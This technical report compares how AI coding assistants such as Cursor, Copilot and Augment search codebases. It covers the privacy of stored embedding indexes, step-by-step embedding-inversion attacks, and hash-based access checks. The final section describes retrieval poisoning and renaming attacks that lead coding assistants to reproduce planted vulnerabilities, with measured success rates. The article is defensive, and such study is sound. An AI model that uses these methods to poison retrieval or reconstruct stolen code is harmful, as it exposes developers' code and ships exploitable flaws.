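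Cursor divides the work similarly. Its agent can start a helper, the Explore subagent, which runs many searches in parallel on a faster model and returns only the relevant findings, according to Cursor's *Search*.

Text search checks the files as they are now, while a semantic index can fall behind. Marti thinks a small lag is safe, but Augment considers even ten minutes too long and tries to update its index within seconds, because developers switch branches often. After a switch, the function in an old result may not exist, and the model may invent details or bring back code that the team has removed. Copilot's results in VS Code may also be out of date for changes that exist only on the developer's machine if the company blocks uploads.

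Vendors ran most of the published comparisons. In Heule and colleagues' trial with Cursor users, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2 per cent when semantic search was unavailable. AI Engineer, in notes on a talk at its 2026 European conference, points out that Cursor's accuracy results predate its Composer 2 model and cannot show how well that model performs. Nor can they show how well the later models that Cursor cited when it dropped the index perform.

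GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test in early 2026, the agent finished tasks in 2 per cent less time with semantic code search, with no change in quality. The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the way GitHub judged quality. This small saving is at least consistent with the agent test by Xue and colleagues, in which grep did about as well as an index.

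These results make Cursor's decision plausible, but the tests used different models, tasks and measures, so they do not show that the advantage of embeddings has shrunk over time. Doubt remains about large projects, where semantic search helped most in Cursor's own user trial. Cursor has not published a comparison on such projects with the models it now uses.

### What local search keeps private

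Under Cursor's old design, the whole payment service passed through Cursor's servers before the developer asked anything. With local search, only the code that the agent finds and reads for a request leaves the machine. An intruder at Cursor would find no new vectors to steal, and colleagues no longer share an index that might reveal restricted code.

Retrieved code still leaves the developer's machine. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that the company sends prompts and code context to model providers, so a password in a file the agent opens is no safer than before. The providers can also change. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. A company that approved Cursor based on its list of providers would have to check the list again.

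Local text search may even send more code for a single question than semantic search does, because an agent that tries five words instead of running one semantic search may collect more matches and open more files before it finds the right function. The Explore subagent keeps most of this code out of the main conversation, but a model still has to read it, so the length of the main conversation is a poor guide to how much code has left the machine. Neither Cursor nor GitHub reported how much code was sent in their tests.

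Some traces of the old system also remain. Cursor's search page still mentions encrypting file paths before sending them to its servers, although staff describe the search as entirely local. Tech Dev Notes found that Cursor's documentation now lists a server address for codebase search that it previously listed for codebase indexing. The documentation changes do not explain what a local search needs to send to that address.

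The user with the version 3.12 problem posted a log showing that Cursor did not start watching the folder for changes because there was no index to build and "no training telemetry to produce". The wording implies that Cursor can also watch files to collect training data. In June 2026, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allowed the company to use code for training when privacy mode was off, and the end of semantic indexing did not by itself change that permission.

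Some text searches run outside the developer's machine. Copilot can search for exact words across GitHub repositories that the developer has never downloaded, which requires GitHub to hold and search the code. Cursor's Cloud Agents run on remote machines and need a copy of the repository there. Cursor encrypts these copies and deletes them when the agent finishes, but it holds the code itself while the agent is working.

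## What could an intruder learn from a stored index?

An intruder who copied everything that Cursor's old design kept about the payment service would have vectors, encrypted file paths, line ranges, hashes and some Git history, but no readable code. Cursor has dropped this design, but Copilot and GitLab still store embeddings. Augment also stores the code itself, so an intruder there could read it without having to reconstruct it from embeddings.

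| Stored item | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | What a chunk is about, and sometimes the wording of a short text | Probably the exact text of a long chunk |
| Encrypted path | The number of files and the shape of the folder tree | Names, unless the intruder can guess them |
| Line range | The position and length of a chunk | The chunk's contents |
| File or chunk hash | Whether the project contains a file that the intruder already has | Any content the intruder cannot guess |
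| Git record | The order of commits and links to public projects | Commit messages and changes to the code |

Cursor suffered a breach in autumn 2026, but vectors can also leak in less obvious ways. *ALGEN* (2025) lists a user extracting too many embeddings through normal access, an attacker taking over an AI agent's connection to the database, and an insider misconfiguring the database.

### Reconstructing text from its embedding

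Embedding inversion means reconstructing the original text from its embedding. No formula runs an embedding model backwards, but an attacker can look for a text whose embedding matches the stolen one. If φ(x) is the embedding of text x and e is the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text with the highest cosine similarity:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ texts that are 32 tokens long.

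Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, made the search practical with a method called vec2text. It trains two language models on texts paired with their embeddings, an inverter and a corrector:

1. The inverter receives the stolen vector and guesses the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
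3. The corrector receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 to bring the guess's vector closer to the target. A more thorough version, called beam search, keeps several of the closest guesses in each round.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German painter. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second still had the wrong day and town but scored 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. A guess can therefore score very high and still contain important errors.

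The inverter alone did not exactly recover any of the 32-token texts embedded with GTR-base, an openly available model. After 50 rounds of correction with beam search, the method exactly recovered 92 per cent of them. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the exact recovery rate fell from 60.9 per cent for texts of about 32 tokens to 8 per cent for texts of about 81 tokens.

Sensitive details can leak even when the text is not recovered exactly. Morris and colleagues also tested short extracts from clinical notes that contained invented patient names. They recovered 26 per cent of the extracts exactly but 89 per cent of the full names.

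Vec2text needs a new inverter and corrector for each embedding model. With ZSInvert, a method from 2025, the attacker must be able to query the embedding model but does not have to train anything. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), ZSInvert uses an ordinary language model to write candidate texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. It then paraphrases and corrects the best candidate, still guided by the vector.

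ZSInvert is better at recovering the meaning of a text than its wording. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran it on embeddings with added noise. The reconstructions had similarities of 0.86 and 0.96 to their targets on two embedding models, but their BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences two texts share (here from 0 to 1), were only about 0.01. Researchers are still developing other approaches, such as the one in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026), which reconstructs text from a vector with a different type of language model.

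### How much code can inversion recover?

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied vec2text to short pieces of code as well as prose. They tested three embedding models on five kinds of text, using 800 samples of each, all 60 to 80 characters long. For the code, they hand-picked one- and two-line snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL. The table shows the percentage of samples recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

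| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Code had the lowest recovery rate on every model. The best result, 9.8 per cent, amounts to about 78 of the 800 snippets.

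A determined attacker might get better results than Elaasar and Lopes, who trained their inverters on English web passages and allowed at most five corrections, without beam search. An attacker could train on code and search for longer. Training the inverter for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a well-funded group could afford.

Real chunks would probably be harder to recover because they are longer. The 1,000-character chunks that Xue and colleagues used for search are more than twelve times as long as the longest of these snippets. Elaasar and Lopes tested only one attack and trained each model once. They did not check how many common snippets a language model could guess without the vector, or measure how well the attack recovers secrets such as passwords or keys.

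No published experiment appears to have inverted embeddings of full-length code chunks, or embeddings from a model built specifically for code. Wang and colleagues did include a short Python test set, on which the standard attack reached a BLEU score of 0.67 without noise. But the samples came from a dataset that pairs programming instructions with solutions, and the researchers do not specify which of the two they embedded.

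The closest evidence on secrets is *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether leaked passwords could be recovered from their embeddings, using 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths. It recovered 36 per cent of the easy passwords, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones from text-embedding-ada-002 vectors, but none from GTR-base vectors. Each vector in this test encoded only a password. In a codebase, a password usually shares its chunk with other code, so it would have less influence on the vector. A long random key is probably among the hardest things to recover, though nobody has measured this for code.

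Seputis and colleagues also found that inverters work best on texts of the length they were trained on. An inverter trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, whereas Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9 per cent with one made for that length. The line ranges in Cursor's index show roughly how long each chunk is, which would help an attacker choose a suitable inverter.

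### What vectors reveal without inversion

An intruder who can query the embedding model can search the stolen index. If the intruder embeds the question "where does the code validate refunds?", the nearest vector will probably belong to the team's refund check. That vector's line range gives the function's length and position in the file. The intruder still can't read the function but knows that it exists and could focus an inversion attack on it.

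The intruder could also compare stolen vectors with embeddings of known programs. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching in *Lost in the Latent Space*, using solutions to 3,712 programming contest problems in C++, Java and Python. Given a solution in one language, the code embedding model voyage-code-3 placed a solution to the same problem in another language among the ten nearest results 98.5 per cent of the time. The general-purpose model text-embedding-3-small did so 17.6 per cent of the time.

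The vectors also carried information about who wrote the code. Sun and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify which of 50 contest programmers had written a program. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.02, the classifiers scored between 0.93 and 0.97 with text-embedding-3-small, depending on the language, and between 0.80 and 0.83 with voyage-code-3.

These classifiers needed labelled examples of each programmer's work. An intruder might find these in an employee's public projects, but a company's formatting rules could remove some of the personal habits that identify an author. Changing the embedding model would not prevent identification, because models that were worse at finding solutions to the same programming problem tended to be better at finding programs by the same author.

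### Was Cursor right that inversion would be difficult?

In the English version of its security page that Willison quotes, Cursor called an inversion attack "somewhat difficult to do here". It reasoned that known attacks needed access to the embedding model and worked by embedding short strings into large vectors. It also acknowledged that someone who broke into the vector database could learn things about the indexed code.

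The experiments support the point about length. The point about access was reasonable for Cursor, which had trained its own embedding model and whose client received paths and line ranges from a search but no vectors. The same defence would be weak for a vendor that uses a commercially available model, such as one of OpenAI's, because anyone can pay to query it.

Newer methods require less access. Raelijohn and colleagues describe an attack called TEIA that needs no queries to the victim's embedding model, only a small set of texts paired with their vectors. An intruder might obtain these pairs by recognising public code in the stolen index. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates vectors from one embedding model to another without any paired examples. In one test between two text embedding models, the correct vector was the closest match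 to the translated one 99 per cent of the time.

Hiding the name of the embedding model offers little protection if the model is well known. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model behind a search system by sending it queries and comparing the documents it returned with those each candidate model would return. The method requires a copy of the searchable documents and a list of candidates that includes the right model, so it would be less useful against a private codebase indexed with a vendor's own model.

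Cursor's position therefore seems fair for the exact recovery of whole functions. Its admission that an intruder could learn something matters more, because an intruder could search and match vectors without recovering the exact code.

### What encrypted paths and hashes give away

Cursor encrypted file paths in pieces, splitting them at every slash and dot. The client kept the key. This allowed the server to filter search results by path without knowing the real names. With made-up encrypted values, the example project might look like this:

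```
Real path                Stored path
payments/refund.py       k7/m2.q9
payments/charge.py       k7/x4.q9
cardlib/client.py        t3/b8.q9
cardlib/README.md        t3/w1.d5
```

An intruder who sees only the right-hand column can tell that the project has two folders with two files each, and that three of the files have the same type. In a larger project, the most common ending probably belongs to the main programming language. The example assumes that the same piece always encrypts to the same value, which fits Cursor's description of the scheme as deterministic.

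Cursor acknowledged that the scheme revealed some of the folder structure. It also mentioned occasional collisions between nonces, which are values that make encryptions under the same key differ. Cursor's nonces were six bytes long, which allows 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, values. If they behaved like random numbers, a project with 50,000 different names would have roughly a 1 in 225,000 chance of any collision. The folder structure is the more serious leak because it is visible in every project.

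The highest line number in a file's stored line ranges gives the file's approximate length, and the ranges show how the indexer divided it. By combining the ranges with the vectors, an intruder could learn, for example, that a file of about 900 lines has a 40-line section on refunds near the end.

*Detecting Vulnerabilities in Encrypted Software Code while Ensuring Code Privacy* (2025) describes a searchable code index that encrypts line numbers and control-flow information to keep them private. But the index is designed to find security flaws, a narrower task than answering free-form questions about code.

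The hashes in Cursor's Merkle tree could reveal which public files a codebase contains. An intruder could hash a public file and look for a match, though they couldn't turn a hash back into code. If the former colleague copied the card library without editing it, its files would match the public version. The intruder would then know which library the payment service uses, perhaps even which release, and could look up its known flaws. The matches would also reveal that `t3/w1.d5` is the library's README, and therefore that `d5` stands for `md`. This works only if Cursor calculates the hashes without a secret key, and its description mentions none.

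Cursor also stored part of each project's Git history. It kept each commit's identifier, parent commits and encrypted file names, but not commit messages, file contents or changes. The parent links still show how many commits a project has and where its branches split and merged.

Commit identifiers are the same in every copy of a repository. If the payment service had started as a copy of a public project with its history intact, its early commits would match the public ones. An intruder could then read the public versions of those commits, including the real file names.

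To let teammates share this history, Cursor derived the key for the file names from the contents of recent commits. Someone who stole only the database would not have those contents. A former employee with a copy of the repository might have them, and anyone could obtain them if the project is public.

### Protecting stored vectors

Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they represent. Elaasar and Lopes advise access controls and deletion rules that suit the sensitivity of the source text. Access controls make theft less likely. Deletion limits how much a thief can take, so under Cursor's six-week rule, a breach would mostly have exposed codebases in recent use. Storing keys separately from data also helps, because a breach of Turbopuffer alone would not have exposed the key that decrypts the file paths.

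Encrypting the database protects vectors on a stolen disk. But an ordinary vector database has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so an intruder who gains the same access as the service can read them too.

One proposed alternative, described in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), multiplies every vector by a secret number that only the user knows. Search still works because cosine similarity ignores length. For a positive secret number s:

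cos(sq, sc) = s²(q · c) / (s|q| × s|c|) = cos(q, c)

The same property makes the protection weak. An intruder can divide each stolen vector by its length, which removes s. If the original vectors had a length of 1, as they do in many systems, this restores them exactly.

Adding random noise initially looked more promising. Morris and colleagues added a small random amount to each number in a vector:

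φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Here ε is random noise and λ controls its strength. At λ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2 per cent, while the reconstruction's BLEU score dropped to 13 per cent of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search became practically useless.

That test used an attacker who had not prepared for noise. The noise disrupts vec2text because the corrector compares two noisy vectors, the stolen one and the one for its own guess. At this noise level, the noise in a 768-number vector has a typical length of 0.28, and the noise in the difference between two such vectors has a typical length of 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks until most of the measured difference is noise.

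Wang and colleagues trained a model to remove much of the noise first, without showing it any clean vectors. The table gives their results for GTR-base on short prose.

| Attack | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| Standard attack on clean vectors | 0.63 |
| Standard attack on noisy vectors | 0.13 |
| Attack trained on noisy vectors | 0.19 |
| Attack that removes noise first | 0.49 |

The prepared attacker regained 78 per cent of the score achieved on clean vectors. Doubling the noise only reduced the score to 0.40. Noise therefore makes an attack harder, but a company should not treat noisy vectors as anonymous.

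Quantization, which rounds the numbers in a vector, is simpler than adding noise because there is no noise level to tune. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to eight bits per number and found that search quality barely changed. Reconstruction became much worse on some datasets. Its BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 out of 100 on one dataset, but only from 36 to 27 on another. They tested only existing inverters, so an attacker who trained one on rounded vectors might recover some of the loss here too.

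Storing the index on the developer's machine, as Instant Grep does, removes the central collection that an intruder could copy. For embeddings, this protection is complete only if the machine also computes them, because a vendor's server that computes them must handle the readable code during indexing.

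## How can teammates share an index without seeing each other's files?

According to Stribling, users' copies of a codebase within an organisation were 92 per cent similar on average, so indexing each copy from scratch repeats most of the work. Before Cursor withdrew its semantic index in mid-2026, a new team member could start from a colleague's index instead. But that index might cover files the newcomer wasn't allowed to see, so the server had to work out which results to withhold.

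### What Cursor gained by reusing an index

Creating the embeddings was the expensive step, and semantic search stayed unavailable until at least 80 per cent of the indexing was done. In January 2026, Cursor published these waiting times before the first search:

| Repository | New index | Reused index | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.87 seconds | 0.525 seconds | 15 times |
| 90th percentile | 2.82 minutes | 1.87 seconds | 90 times |
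| 99th percentile | 4.03 hours | 21 seconds | 690 times |

The last row describes very large repositories, since only 1 per cent took longer. The 21 seconds was the wait for a first search, and the copying and updating continued in the background afterwards. The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds* instead gives it as the time needed to index such a codebase.

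Reusing an index also cost less, because turbopuffer, which stored the vectors, charged half its usual price for writing copied data. The client probably also sent less code to Cursor, since it did not have to upload every file again.

### Finding a colleague's index

The client first calculated the new project's Merkle tree and derived a similarity hash, or simhash, from the file hashes in it. Ordinary hashes show only whether two projects are identical, but similar projects have similar simhashes, so a server can look for a close match.

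A classic way to make a simhash is to take the majority value of each binary digit across the files' hashes. Suppose a project has three files with the hashes 1011, 1001 and 0010 (real ones are far longer). The majority digits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the simhash is 1011. If an edit changes the last file's hash to 0100, only the third majority digit changes, and the simhash becomes 1001. In a project with thousands of files, one edit would change few digits of the simhash or none. Stribling does not specify which method Cursor used.

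The rest of the process worked like this:

1. The client sent the simhash to Cursor's server.
2. The server searched the simhashes of other indexes belonging to the same user or team, and accepted a match only if it was close enough.
3. The server started copying the matching index. In the meantime, the newcomer's searches ran on the colleague's original.
4. The client uploaded its full Merkle tree, which linked each encrypted path to a file hash. The server stored these hashes as content proofs, meaning evidence that the client already held the files.
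5. During each search, the server dropped any result whose file hash was not in the client's tree.
6. Merkle tree updates removed the remaining differences. Once the two root hashes matched, the server deleted the content proofs and searched the newcomer's own index without them.

The newcomer ended up with a separate copy because, as turbopuffer explains, each combination of user and codebase had its own collection of vectors.

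### Two developers and a confidential folder

Suppose Maya has indexed the payment service together with a folder of fraud rules, which the company keeps in a restricted repository. Tom, a contractor, has the rest of the project but not that folder, and he has edited `charge.py`. When he opens the project, the server finds Maya's index and starts copying it. Until the update finishes, the server treats the files as follows:

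| File | Hash in Maya's index | Hash in Tom's tree | When Tom searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| payments/refund.py | a1 | a1 | The server can return it |
| payments/charge.py | b1 | b2 | The server drops Maya's version |
| cardlib/client.py | c1 | c1 | The server can return it |
| fraud/rules.py | f1 | None | The server drops it |

If Tom asks where the code blocks suspicious refunds, the closest chunk is probably in `fraud/rules.py`, but the server withholds it. The search also misses `charge.py`, which Tom is allowed to see, because the index does not yet contain his version. The update then adds that version to his copy of the index and deletes the entry for the fraud rules.

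### Does a hash prove that someone has the file?

Stribling writes that only someone who has a file can compute its hash. Augment Code's *Securing the code that writes code* (2025) makes the same argument about Augment's own check and adds that nobody can guess the hash.

This is true of computing the hash of a file with unpredictable contents. But a server that only compares hashes can't tell whether the client computed a hash or copied it from a source such as a log, a list of checksums or an old backup. A complete Merkle tree doesn't prove that the client has the file either, because folder hashes depend only on the hashes beneath them. Anyone who knew f1 could build a valid tree that included it.

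Some files are also predictable enough to guess. If a settings file follows a known template and only a four-digit code is unknown, the file has 10,000 possible versions, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second.

Cloud storage companies faced this problem earlier with deduplication, which means storing one copy of a file that many customers have. To save bandwidth, a customer's client can send the file's hash first. If the server already has the file, the client skips the upload and the server records the customer as another owner. *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems* (Halevi, Harnik and colleagues, 2011) showed that an attacker who knew only the hash could claim a file this way and then download the whole file.

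Their remedy, a proof of ownership, makes the client show that it holds the data itself. One version uses a Merkle tree for a single file, with blocks of the file at the bottom:

1. The server keeps the root hash of the tree.
2. It asks the client for several blocks, chosen at random each time.
3. The client sends those blocks and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root.
4. The server recalculates the root and accepts the proof only if it matches.

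Someone who has only a hash cannot supply the blocks. If an attacker has a share p of the blocks and the server requests k of them, the chance of passing is roughly pᵏ. When the server requests 20 blocks, an attacker with half the file's blocks has about a one in a million chance of passing, but an attacker with 95 per cent of them has a 36 per cent chance. The scheme therefore first encodes the file in a longer, redundant form, so that anyone who cannot rebuild the whole file is missing a large share of the encoded blocks.

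Xu, Chang and Zhou (2013), in *Weak Leakage-Resilient Client-side Deduplication of Encrypted Data in Cloud Storage*, say the resulting guarantee holds even if a limited amount of information about the file leaks. Halevi and colleagues built one variant and found that it added little overhead compared with the vulnerable method.

A proof of this kind could work for a company that does not store source code, because the server needs only the root hash. But many source files are so short that a few blocks would make up the whole file. Checking all 50,000 files in a large project would also use up much of the time saved by reusing an index. A server could instead challenge the client only about the files that contain the results it is about to return, but this would add a network exchange to each search.

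### What a copied hash could unlock

If Tom had obtained f1 and Cursor's server had accepted it, he could have learned that a relevant chunk existed and how long it was. He still could not have read the fraud rules, because his client read code from his own disk and the file was not there.

The consequences could be more serious with Augment, which stores the code itself and says the hash is what lets a client retrieve content from a file. If the server checks nothing else about that file, someone with a copied hash could retrieve the code. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on either company's product.

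Stribling doesn't say whether the server ever requested more than a hash, or how Tom's client would interpret paths that Maya's client had encrypted. The two clients might have shared a key, or the server might have matched files by hash and returned Tom's own encrypted paths.

It is also unclear whether the server removed forbidden results before or after choosing the best matches. If it chose ten and then removed one, Tom would receive nine and might guess that something was hidden. These are questions for a security reviewer, and they aren't evidence that the product had a flaw.

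### Augment's index for each developer

Augment gives each developer a personal index but stores the overlapping parts only once per customer. The embeddings for a large codebase can take up 10 GB, and the company keeps much of this in fast memory because it runs several searches on every keystroke. Separate copies for 100 developers would need about a terabyte.

Augment's editor extension calculates a SHA-256 hash for each file and uploads any file whose hash is not already in the customer's index. With each request, it sends the hashes of the relevant files, and the search covers only those files. In Augment Code's example, two developers have three files each and one file in common. The first developer's searches do not include the colleague's other two files, because the first developer's extension does not send the hashes of those files.

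Cursor used content proofs only until the copied index was up to date, whereas Augment checks possession on every request. However, if the server does not need a file during the upload step, the client can infer that someone else in the company has already indexed an identical one.

Along with the hash, each request to Augment carries a short-lived token that identifies the user, the organisation and the user's permissions within it, so a stranger with a stolen hash would still need access to an account.

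Augment Code's *Security & Privacy* promotes proof of possession as a way to avoid "complex authorization management". This is useful when a company has code in many places with different access rules, for example after an acquisition or while working with contractors. However, access then depends on the files on a developer's machine, which may differ from those the company currently allows the developer to see.

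### Checking repository permissions

GitHub and GitLab host the repositories, so they already know who may read each one. GitHub (2023) described a text search index that covered almost 45 million repositories and stored identical files only once, which reduced 115 TB of code to about 28 TB. GitHub also measured how similar repositories were, but it used the results to avoid processing the same files twice. Access depended on permissions:

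1. The server added a condition to each query, limiting it to public repositories and private ones that the user could access.
2. The index returned the matching files.
3. The server checked permissions again and then returned the top 100 results.

The first check keeps forbidden files from taking any of those 100 places, and the second is a safeguard in case the first fails.

GitHub has published less about permission checks in Copilot's semantic index. According to VS Code's documentation, GitHub builds this index once per repository and users must sign in, with extra permission sometimes needed for private repositories. Organisations can exclude files, but GitHub applies the exclusion when it passes results to Copilot Chat, so an excluded file may still be in the index.

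GitLab's *Semantic Search* describes a search that finds the nearest vectors, filters them by criteria such as project or file path, and then removes anything the user cannot access. GitLab's *Code Embeddings*, a design document, describes a database that stores the text of each chunk beside its vector, so a mistake in the permission check could expose code even to a user who has no copy of the file.

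Repository permissions also usually apply to the whole repository, so if the fraud rules were in the same repository as the payment code, anyone who could read one could read the other. Content proofs work file by file, but they would protect the fraud rules folder only if Tom's copy of the project lacked it. With either method, the company has to put the fraud rules in a separate repository to keep them from Tom.

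### When developers use different branches

A search can also return code that the developer is allowed to see but is not using. Suppose Tom switches to a branch with a rewritten `refund.py`. The file's hash changes, so Augment's extension sends the new hash, and Tom's searches no longer return the old version. Both versions can stay in the shared store, and Maya can still search the old one.

GitLab updates its semantic index only when someone pushes code to a project's default branch, so Tom's search could return the old function. GitLab's designers considered three ways to support other branches:

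- **Index only the changed files.** This saves storage, but a search may return two versions of the same file.
- **Record which branches contain each file.** With four branches, the code 1100 would mean that a file is in the first two. This avoids duplicates, but the records need updating whenever the branches change.
- **Follow Git's own tree structure.** This is the most accurate option, but the designers had no clear plan for building it.

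Graphite, which makes code review software, borrowed Git's structure for its code search. It stores the contents of each file version once and keeps a list of the versions in each commit. A search returns only file versions on the chosen commit's list. This list resembles the list of hashes that Augment's extension sends, but it comes from Git's records, so a user cannot add a copied hash to it.

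### When someone loses access

Suppose the company removes Maya from the fraud team. A server that checks permissions during each search should stop returning the fraud rules to her soon afterward. There may be a short delay if the server caches access data. GitHub's text search cached some, and its 2023 description does not say for how long.

The change doesn't affect a possession check. Maya's laptop still has the files, so their hashes still pass. This gives her little that she couldn't get by opening the files. When a colleague edits a file, its hash changes, so her old hash doesn't unlock the new version.

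A developer who deletes the files but keeps a list of their hashes is harder to block. If the server stores code and accepts a hash as sufficient proof that someone has a file, it could still send that developer the old versions. To prevent this, the company would need to disable the developer's account or have the provider delete the stored files.

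## How can planted code change the code an assistant writes?

Retrieved code can do harm even if it contains no command. Coding assistants search for existing code because it shows how a project does things, and models tend to imitate what they are given. If the retrieved code has a security flaw, the new code may have the same flaw.

Suppose the copied card library has a function that opens a customer's receipt using a file name the customer supplies, without checking that the name refers to a receipt. The developer asks the assistant for a similar function that opens refund statements. The assistant finds the library's function, follows its structure and also leaves out the check. A customer could use the new function to read other files on the server, a flaw known as path traversal. Ordinary requests would still work, so routine tests might not reveal the problem.

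The model receives the same text whether a programmer wrote the library's function by mistake or, as in retrieval poisoning, someone planted it deliberately.

### Two conditions for success

The planted chunk must first rank among the top k results, where k is the number of chunks that the search passes to the model. The model must then reproduce the flaw. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

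P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(flaw reproduced, given retrieval)

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) measured both in *CodePoisonRAG*. They planted 85 flawed functions in Java and C among 12,053 benign ones, at most one for each programming task they expected a user to request. The search ranked functions by their embeddings, re-ranked the best candidates with a cross-encoder and passed the top three to the model. The first two rows of the table are for Code Llama 13B, Meta's programming model. In the second row, a defence called CodeGuarder added advice about relevant security flaws to the prompt.

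| Requests | Planted code retrieved | Flaw reproduced after retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 expected tasks | 85 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 79 of 85 (0.93) |
| 85 expected tasks, with security advice | 84 of 85 | 60 of 84 | 60 of 85 (0.71) |
| 50 unexpected tasks | 8 of 50 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 50 (0.12) |

For the unexpected tasks, flawed code reached the prompt 16% of the time, and the model reproduced it in 75% of those cases, giving an overall success rate of 12%. Most of the fall in success came from retrieval. The model usually copied the flawed code it received even though the attacker had prepared it for a different task, but eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The security advice barely affected retrieval and worked by making the model less likely to copy the flaw.

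The perfect retrieval in the first row is partly due to the test's design, because each request described what one of the planted functions did. But the exact wording of the requests mattered little. When Gadey and colleagues paraphrased them, all 85 planted functions stayed in the top three, and Code Llama reproduced 78 of the flaws instead of 79.

### What one planted example can do

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the often-repeated figure that a single planted example can make 48 per cent of a model's code vulnerable. This earlier experiment used the same 12,053 functions, which come from real projects and each have a secure and a vulnerable version. The secure versions formed the searchable collection. For each request, the simulated attacker knew what the user would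 ask and added the vulnerable function that most closely matched the request. The search then gave the model one example to work from.

The table shows the percentage of generated code that was vulnerable before and after the attacker added one function. The embedding search used the JINA model, and the keyword search used BM25.

| Model | Embedding search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 29 → 48 | 27 → 33 |
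| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25 → 44 | 28 → 33 |
| GPT-4o | 26 → 42 | 27 → 30 |
| Llama 3 | 18 → 34 | 22 → 28 |

To reach the 48 per cent figure, the attacker planted a separate function for each request, rather than one function that affected them all. Without planted code, 29 per cent of Code Llama's output was already vulnerable, so the attack added 19 percentage points. Planting nine functions per request instead of one raised the total only to 53 per cent.

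The results also allow a rough estimate of how often Code Llama copied a flaw that it saw. With embedding search, the planted function was the retrieved example for 38 per cent of requests. Suppose the other 62 per cent of requests kept the original rate of 29 per cent, and let p be the rate when the model received a planted function:

0.48 = 0.38p + 0.62 × 0.29, so p ≈ 0.79

This is close to the six out of eight that Gadey and colleagues found for unexpected tasks. Both figures include some flaws that the model would have written anyway.

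An attacker who cannot predict the requests has a much harder job. Lin and colleagues simulated such an attack by spreading vulnerable functions across the most common kinds of code in the collection. Planting about 2,400 of them, equal to 20 per cent of the collection, raised Code Llama's rate of vulnerable code from 29 to 36 per cent. Few outsiders could add that much code to a company's project without anyone noticing. The publisher of a specialised library can predict requests more easily, because people who download a card payment library, for example, will probably ask for payment code.

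Gadey and colleagues improved on the earlier attack by writing a flawed version of a suitable function for each task. Lin and colleagues had relied on whatever vulnerable code already existed, which might have done a somewhat different job. The newer attack worked on three models:

| Model | Success without security advice | Success with security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 0.93 | 0.71 |
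| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

These rates also include flaws that would have appeared without an attack. When the researchers replaced the planted functions with secure ones, Code Llama still wrote the targeted flaw in 25 of the 85 tasks, so the planted code accounts for about 54 of the 79 successes.

All the planted functions in these tests had comments that wrongly described the code as safe. The comments made little difference, since the attack succeeded 77 times out of 85 without them. A filter that looks only for suspicious comments would therefore miss most of the danger.

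Models reproduce some flaws more often than others. All three models reproduced code injection, in which a program runs user-supplied text as code, in ten out of ten cases. They reproduced unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, in only five out of ten. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often replaced it with a safer alternative.

Both teams used language models to decide whether the generated code was vulnerable, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When Lin and colleagues checked samples by hand, the model's verdicts were correct 72 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the programming language. Gadey and colleagues used two models to judge the same Qwen output. The larger model counted the attack as successful in 80 per cent of cases and the smaller one in every case. Adding security advice to the prompt lowered the rate to 40 per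 cent according to the larger model and 61 per cent according to the smaller one.

### When the planted code has no flaw

The planted code doesn't have to be vulnerable. In Štorek and colleagues' XOXO attack, the attacker only renames elements like variables and functions in shared code, so a security scan of the changes has no planted vulnerability to detect. But a language model responds to names as well as to what the code does, and some new names make it write worse code.

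The code was usually unsafe because it left something out. In one case, GPT 4.1 normally checked user-supplied text for line breaks before putting it in a web response header, but it omitted the check after the researchers renamed a function elsewhere in the prompt. The resulting code looked reasonable and worked, but an attacker could have used line breaks to insert false headers.

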